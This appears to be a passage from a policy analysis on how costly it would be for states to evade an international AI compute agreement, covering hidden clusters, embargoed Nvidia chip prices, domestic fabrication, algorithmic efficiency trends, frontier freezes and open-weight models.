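North Korea has much less to lose, because other countries have already cut off most of its trade. A complete ban on its recorded exports would reduce its national income by about 1.4%. New sanctions are therefore least likely to deter states already under heavy sanctions, though these states are also among the least able to buy a cluster.

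### How large a hidden AI project could be

Available estimates for covert AI projects cover their size rather than their cost. The most detailed come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to keep nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, wrote parts of the scenario, so his account isn't independent.

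In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of a world total of about 200 million. More broadly, the group estimates that a state which prepared for a year could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing outside the agreement without clear evidence of a violation. Its median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of later discovery. The group says its members had different intuitions about these numbers. It has kept revising the scenario, most recently in late September according to TIMEWELL (2026), so figures from different versions may not match.

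The 98.5% figure looks optimistic beside what researchers have achieved with public information. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI had traced 78% of the world's frontier chips to an owner (15.7 million of 20.2 million). Governments that could inspect manufacturers' sales records should do better. Each additional percentage point of 200 million chips left untraced is 2 million chips, enough for four projects of the size in the scenario.

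Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was trying to hide them. If someone was trying, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 can't be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 10,000 figure depends on a single piece of open research, and the review warns that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. It also says that active concealment has not been studied enough.

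The next table shows the cost of clusters of these sizes at $31,000 to $36,000 per H100-equivalent, the open-market cost in late 2026. It also shows how long each cluster would take to reach two of the training-run limits that Koopmanschap and Barten found in published proposals, assuming the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Price (billions of dollars) | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
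|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.31–0.36 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3.1–3.6 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 16–18 | 14 hours | 2 months |
| 1.5 million | 47–54 | 5 hours | 20 days |

Almost any government could afford a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could break the stricter limit within a month but could not realistically break the looser one. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets an even lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which such a site would reach in three days. Many more states could therefore afford to violate a strict limit than a loose one.

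The 500,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $4 billion a year over four years. A state spending 0.4% of its GDP would need an economy of roughly $1 trillion to afford this, and about 20 states have one that large.

### Why a hidden project could be far behind

Breaking a limit is much easier than catching up with the leading developers. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research and development, so the covert project has about 1/200 of the computing power of the lawful projects combined.

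If the largest lawful developer has a tenth of that research computing, or 10 million H100-equivalents, the covert project has a twentieth as much as that developer. The computation used in frontier training runs has been growing fivefold each year, so the covert project could train a model about as large as the one that developer trained a little under two years earlier. It would also have far fewer chips for experiments. *Introducing Plan A* says the AI Futures Project expects such a project to need more than ten years before its AI could improve itself fast enough to give its owner a decisive advantage.

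That delay depends on how the regime works. In the scenario, the number of lawful chips keeps growing, while new training methods are strictly limited. A covert project can use leaked methods but can't get more chips that way, so the lawful projects stay ahead. If the regime instead shut down chip production and dismantled the lawful clusters, even a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips might be among the largest left. The same $3 billion or so would then put the covert project in a much stronger position.

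The scenario's agreement begins about a year before AI systems can take over programming from people. The group thinks covert projects would be much more dangerous if the agreement began later, when a small number of chips could already support a great deal of research.

A state that uses its existing chips for a covert project gives up the money those chips could earn. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) reports that renting a B300, one of Nvidia's best chips, cost $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November. A B300 is worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a state that kept 500,000 H100-equivalents off the market for a year would forgo about $12.6 billion in rent. This estimate is too high, because renting out that many chips would lower the price.

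Nobody has published a measured cost for hiding the site itself, but it may matter less than the cost of the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, doubling the cost of land, buildings and utility works would make the whole cluster only 32% more expensive.

### What embargoed chips cost

The United States bars Nvidia from selling the B300 chip to China, but Chinese law doesn't forbid trading it. Three resellers quoted about 22 million yuan ($3 million) for a server with eight of these chips, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Washington Post reporters heard quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million for the same kind of server in a Shenzhen market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

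Earlier reports show how quickly the price rose. They include The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China* (a Reuters story from April), TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, The Insider's Russian-language *WP*, and Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026). The last column of the table assumes that one server equals 20 H100-equivalents.

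| Date | Price of one server in China | Reported by | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $560,000) | Freedom Bunker | $28,000 |
| April 2026 | $1 million | The Standard | $50,000 |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | TechSpot | $55,000 |
| September 2026 | $2 million | The Insider | $100,000 |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | Downing | $140,000 |
| Late November 2026 | $3–3.4 million | Tom's Hardware | $150,000–170,000 |

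The premium over the American price is less certain because Nvidia doesn't publish that price. TechSpot puts it at about $400,000, Tom's Hardware at $500,000 to $600,000, and Freedom Bunker at $770,000 to $1.2 million. The late-November price was five or six times the American price by Tom's Hardware's figures, but 2.5 to 4 times by Freedom Bunker's.

The Chinese prices are also mostly asking prices, which may differ from what buyers paid. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warns that some sellers may be middlemen or scammers. Several reports rely on a few traders in one city, who have a reason to overstate prices.

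Completed deals are better evidence, but they are older. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds that chips resold in China in 2024 and 2025 typically cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In two large cases where both prices are known, chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million, and chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. These ratios, 2.1 and 1.3, are far below those of late 2026.

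American enforcement explains much of the rise. The Standard reports that the price nearly doubled in early 2026 as a crackdown reduced supply, although strong demand from Chinese technology companies also raised it. The price rose again in November, when a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips in other countries' data centers. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s came up for resale at about the same time, and American rental prices fell. Chips were therefore getting cheaper for buyers who could obtain them legally, while Chinese buyers paid more.

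At $3 million a server, an H100-equivalent costs $150,000, or about $160,000 including its share of a building. A cluster of 100,000 would cost $16 billion, four to five times the $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion it would cost on the open market. Spread over four years, that is $4 billion a year, which only 22 states could pay with 0.4% of their GDP, compared with 54 at open-market prices. With 1% of GDP, the number of states that could pay falls from 80 at open-market prices to between 37 and 54.

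These counts are only a guide, because the price applies to China under one set of rules. A state that bought its chips before a regime began would pay no premium. One that started buying afterwards might pay much more than $160,000, since the regime would cover every country.

### Making chips at home

A state that can't buy chips could try to make them. Published budgets suggest that one advanced chip factory costs about as much as one of the largest AI campuses. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government support, has estimated that it needs about 5 trillion yen, or roughly $33 billion, to start mass production of advanced chips in 2027. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, said in March 2025 that it would invest $165 billion in six factories, two packaging plants and a research center in Arizona.

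Spread over five years, Rapidus's $33 billion is $6.6 billion a year. A state spending 0.4% of its GDP would need an economy of about $1.65 trillion to cover that, and between 15 and 22 states have one at least that large. But Rapidus licenses technology from IBM and buys machines from ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the lithography equipment used for the most advanced chips. A state under an embargo would have to develop substitutes for both, and there is no credible estimate of what that would cost.

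In 2024, China set up its third national fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). Companies and local governments invest in the industry as well. Still, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects the peak output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to fall well short of Chinese demand. It estimates that without chip exports to China or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China would.

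The advantage may be smaller in practice. The estimate depends on the kind of arithmetic used to compare the chips. China can also make up some of the gap by running more of its slower chips on its ample electricity, as Nvidia's chief executive has argued. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported in April that large Chinese technology companies were scrambling to buy Huawei chips after a new AI model performed well on them. A state with less electricity and a smaller chip industry could not compensate in these ways.

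Domestic chip production is realistic only for a defiant project. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to stay true for some years.

### When nobody will sell

Under an embargo, the number of chips that reach buyers depends mainly on enforcement, so spending an extra billion dollars mostly takes chips from other buyers and raises the price for everyone. The extra money may bring in a few more sellers, but it can't increase the supply as it would in an open market, where manufacturers respond to higher prices by making more chips.

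The Chinese market seemed to be approaching that point in late 2026. One Shenzhen reseller said B300 servers had "long been out of stock", for rent as well as for sale, and offered older chips instead. A trader quoted by Hindustan Times expected supplies to run out within two or three months. Another, quoted by The Insider, thought demand would become very low if the price rose much further. At American rates, $3 million would rent eight B300s for about six years, longer than chips usually remain useful, so buyers would pay that much only if they couldn't rent.

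Anthropic similarly argues that export controls limit how much computing power China has, even though Chinese companies have plenty of money. Anthropic competes with those companies and has an interest in the controls, but the prices support its argument.

Many chips have reached China despite the controls. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had arrived illegally by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the trade investigators have discovered. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI estimates 480,000. The covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario would have needed slightly more than that year's supply, which in reality went to many buyers.

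A regime that tracked chips from the factory would probably let far fewer through. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes tracking chips as more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten list ASML, TSMC and only three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. If a regime cut the 2025 flow by 90%, to 48,000 H100-equivalents a year, and one state bought half of them, that state would need more than four years to collect 100,000, however much it was willing to pay.

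A defiant state that already has a large cluster can keep using it, but its computing capacity would shrink every year unless it could replace its chips. If chips last four years, maintaining a stock of 1 million H100-equivalents requires 250,000 replacements a year, about half of what entered China illegally in 2025.

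## Price trends and the number of states able to pay

An embargo makes chips scarce, but a state also needs fewer of them each year to train a model of a given quality. The earlier counts of states use prices from 2025 and 2026, which are changing. The cost of reaching a fixed level of model performance falls severalfold each year, so more states can afford to match an old model. Fewer can afford to match the newest one, because the cost of building the best model in the world is rising.

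Nuclear prices fell much more slowly. By two loosely comparable estimates, the cost of a small centrifuge plant fell by a factor of about 23 between the late 1960s and 2014. If the cost of an AI capability falls threefold each year, the same drop takes less than three years.

### Cheaper training also helps the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how the same improvements can help poor and rich developers at once. In 2017, training a program to label photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. The computing cost of a fixed capability is:

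Cost = operations needed ÷ operations per dollar

Better algorithms halved the number of operations needed for this task about every nine months, and better chips doubled the number of operations per dollar about every two years. Together, these trends should make the task about 3.6 times cheaper each year, close to the 3.8 times implied by the ImageNet prices.

Falling costs let more developers afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call an access effect. Falling costs also have a performance effect, giving every developer a better model for the same money. By the time a poorer developer can match an old frontier model, the richest has used the same improvements to build a better one. The richest developers have also raised their budgets faster than everyone else, which widens the gap.

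The gap between the leaders and others can close where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had little left to gain and others could catch up. A regime that stopped frontier development would impose a similar ceiling by law.

Suppose the best model now costs $1 billion a year to build. The cost of matching it falls by a factor of three each year, while the cost of building a frontier model grows by a factor of 2.4, the historical rate for training runs. The table shows the situation two years later for states that spend 0.4% of their GDP.

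| Goal | Yearly budget | GDP needed | States able to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the best model today | $1 billion | $250 billion | 54 |
| Match that model two years later | $111 million | $28 billion | More than 98 |
| Build the best model two years later | $5.8 billion | $1.4 trillion | 15 to 22 |

If frontier costs grow 3.5-fold a year, in line with the newer estimate, the best model will cost $12 billion after two years. Only about seven states could pay that much.

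A state that keeps its budget at $1 billion can still build better models over time. At these rates, after two years it could match a model that was the world's best about 11 months earlier, and after five years it would be a little over two years behind. Whether this lag matters depends on what the state wants the model for. An old model may be good enough to run a tax office, but even a small lead can be decisive in what Pilz and colleagues call zero-sum competition, where one side gains only by beating the other.

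### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

In an open market, chip operations per dollar have grown by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year on recent estimates, about the same as the older rate of doubling every two years. In China, however, the resale price of an H100-equivalent rose more than fivefold in the year to late November 2026. Even if algorithms had become three times as efficient over that year, a fixed capability would have become nearly twice as expensive for anyone who relied on resellers there.

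The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. They started from an established formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

Loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. Ho and colleagues treated better algorithms as if they increased N and D by a constant percentage each year, and fitted those percentages to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), or fell nearly threefold a year.

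This method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any date. Anson Ho now calls that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He cites a critic, Parker Whitfill, who argues that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores in place of loss. They put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of capability and assumed that:

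Capability = k × log(FLOP) + b

k measures the gain from extra computation, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models in one family share training methods. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for the same performance therefore fell by a factor of about six each year, which is the exponential of 0.297 divided by 0.168.

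Only 12 models determine k, and the results differ by model family. The original Llama models imply a fall by a factor of 5 each year, Llama 2 implies a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 implies a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but can't explain it. Without it, the estimate would be between 4 and 5.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The post measures how quickly later developers matched a capability with less computation. For each of a series of scores on a general index of capability, it fits a line through the models that had reached that score with the least computation to date. The computation needed fell by a factor of 16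 a year on the median line and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba suggest that such speeds are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training computation. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction in computation per year.

But some of the lines have only a handful of points, and the line for one score fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the benchmark study, criticised the method in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He first blamed the high estimate on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which were unusually wasteful models. He withdrew that point after removing both models lowered the average only to 44× a year and left the median at 16×. He also objected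 that developers increasingly train models to do well on tests and that reasoning models shift some of the cost from training to use, and these objections are harder to answer.

The author and Shah disagreed more about method than about their forecasts. The author predicted that the computation needed to match one recent model would fall 20-fold over the following year, and Shah predicted a fall of about 13-fold. Shah also agreed that a 3-fold yearly fall was too low a figure for catching up.

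In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of using a trained model, not the cost of training it. They multiplied the number of tokens that models used on science, mathematics and programming tests by the lowest price any provider charged. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year.

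To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Competition between providers keeps the prices of these models close to cost. After adjusting for cheaper chips, they found that prices fell by a factor of about 3 each year. They assumed that chip costs fall by 30% a year, but the Epoch AI estimate they cite is a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar, which means costs fall by 23%. Correcting this would raise their estimate slightly, to about 3.5.

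A bigger weakness is that this result counts only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given score on the science test fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than the gain from chips alone. Progress may still be rapid, since many developers aim at something other than a cheap score on one test, but a follower benefits from it only by using the most efficient methods.

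Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both trends can occur together. If each unit of use becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much use, the best result costs 10 times as much.

| Estimate | Cost measured | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
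| Ho and colleagues, models of 2012–2023 | Pre-training computation | 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmark study | Training computation | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Training computation to catch up | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 around the author's own guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | All training computation | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of use, algorithms only | 3 times | 1.4 to 7.9 |

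For planning, a reasonable central estimate is that costs fall by a factor of 6 a year, and a cautious one is a factor of 3. The higher estimates better describe followers who can learn from an existing, more capable model. None of these rates applies to staff or buildings, which don't get cheaper when algorithms improve.

### If a regime froze the frontier

A moving frontier protects the richest developers, because they keep finding new capabilities while old ones spread. Under a freeze, they would lose that protection. Suppose a regime stopped all frontier development when the best project cost $10 billion a year, and suppose everyone obeyed except a few secret followers. A follower with $100 million a year would have to wait for the cost to fall a hundredfold:

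Years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

| Yearly fall in cost | Years until $1 billion is enough | Years until $100 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (better chips only) | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 20 times | 0.8 | 1.5 |

If costs fell by a factor of three each year, the number of states able to build the forbidden model for 0.4% of GDP would rise from 10 to 54 in about two years. After another two years, it would be more than 98, over half the countries in the world.

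These waiting times are calculated as if the whole budget went to computing. A hundred staff at $500,000 each would cost $50 million, leaving the poorest follower only half its budget for chips and power. At an improvement rate of 3 times a year, halving the computing budget adds nearly eight months to the wait. If chip prices also fell by a factor of 1.4 each year, the wait would drop from 4.2 years to 3.2.

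A regime that limited computation would face a related problem, because the same number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. After two years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, the same site could train an equally capable model in about three days. To hold capability constant, the regime would have to cut its limit to about a ninth over those two years, and its inspectors would have to find correspondingly smaller sites.

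### Would the gains continue without frontier experiments?

The table assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate after the freeze. This is doubtful because some improvements work much better at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small versions of transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, an older design. The models had at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

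They then extrapolated to the size of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, where they could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times since 2012. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes save more computation as models grow. Everything else they measured gave a gain of only 2.6 times over 11 years, or about 9% a year. At that rate, the hundredfold fall would take 53 years.

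Ending frontier experiments could therefore slow progress in two ways. Models would stop growing, so known methods would stop yielding larger gains, and researchers would have trouble finding new methods that help only at scale. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, some improvements that depend on scale bring almost no benefit in small tests, or even make results worse. Gundlach and colleagues list regulation among the limits on computing that could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

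But 53 years is surely too long. The estimate extrapolates across several orders of magnitude from tiny experiments. Those experiments also didn't test improvements in data, which may matter more than new designs. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

During a freeze, developers could still improve training data by selecting better text, writing exercises and generating material with existing models. They could also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training computation. Anyone with access to the last frontier models could still distill them after a freeze. Companies would also keep looking for ways to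 make permitted models cheaper, and a secret project could use whatever they published.

It is unclear how much they would publish. The leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as training. If little were published, a follower would depend on leaks, hiring and rediscovering ideas with few chips for experiments.

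The fall in cost would probably also slow as a capability aged. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest range of scores on the science test fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price for the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. New capabilities seem to have more waste to remove. If the computation needed fell by an average factor of 1.5 a year, which is an assumption, and chips improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, the hundredfold fall would take a little over six years. A freeze would give governments more time than recent trends suggest, but the forbidden model would still become affordable to many more states.

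### Do small projects benefit as much?

If gains from better algorithms depend on scale, poor developers should benefit less than rich ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms improved about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from hardware. They conclude that larger developers have gained far more.

That matters much less for a government than for a student with one chip. At the price per FLOP of Grok 4's training run, $100 million buys nearly 10²⁶ FLOP, about 7,000 times the 2023 scale in their calculation. Even a site limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could reach about 77 times that 2023 scale. A state's forbidden project would be small only compared with those of the leading companies, so it could use most of the methods already known to work at scale.

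Experiments are a bigger difficulty for small projects. A leader can test an idea at several sizes before committing to it, while a follower with $100 million might have enough computing for only one serious attempt. As with nuclear weapons, it helps a follower to know that some method works, and it saves the most when it knows which one.

### Training a model is only part of the cost

A state that can train a model may not be able to afford to use it widely. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. At that price, $100 million would pay for about 33,000 tasks, too few to support an army or a civil service.

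Cheaper training can make a model more expensive to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B needed a tenth of its predecessor's training computation, but it cost more to run because it generated many more tokens for each answer. The estimates of training efficiency exclude this expense, so they understate what recent models cost a state that uses them heavily.

The shortage would ease under a freeze. If the price of using a fixed capability kept falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a $3,000 task would cost between $30 and $120 after two years. But the leaders would benefit from the same fall in price and would still have many more chips. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use this advantage defensively by running more or faster copies of a model, even after a follower had matched its quality.

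Some harmful uses need very little computing. MIRI cites an experiment in which language models wrote working attacks on software for about $24 each, so a small state could carry out thousands of them for less than the salary of one leading researcher. The number of states that could train a forbidden model is therefore a fair guide to how many could use it for narrow purposes like this, but an overestimate of how many could use it to change their economies or armed forces.

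### Open-weight models

A follower may not need to train a model from scratch, because anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model or train it further. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

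The true lag is probably longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Open-weight models also do worse in some fields that a regime might care about. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills in October 2026.

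Even a seven-month lag is much shorter than the years a poor state would have to wait for training to become cheap enough. If open-weight developers could finish catching up after a freeze and publish the model, every state, whatever its budget, would have access to the capability level at the freeze within months and would pay only to run the model.

The hardware needed to run a model can cost very little. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave up to 16 H100s unmonitored. These chips are worth about $500,000 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so a state could run at least one copy of a model like DeepSeek-V3 within that limit. Serving a whole country would take far more chips.

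An open-weight model also makes a better starting point for a forbidden project. A state could train it further for a military task or use its answers to train another model. Neither method would take the state past the frontier without more computing, but the state would avoid paying to repeat most of the publisher's work.

These savings depend on companies continuing to release model parameters, which they do for commercial reasons and can stop at any time. A regime would also have a strong reason to forbid new releases above its limit. If it did, a follower would have the last permitted model and would have to pay for further progress itself. That model would fall further behind each month if the frontier kept moving under the regime, but would stay only a few months behind if the regime froze the frontier.

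A ban wouldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded, which is why Pilz and colleagues describe the release of parameters as irreversible. They also warn that governments may try to steal the parameters of closed models. A government that succeeded would avoid the cost of training, as it would by downloading released parameters. Neither withholding the parameters from publication nor higher chip prices would prevent such a theft.
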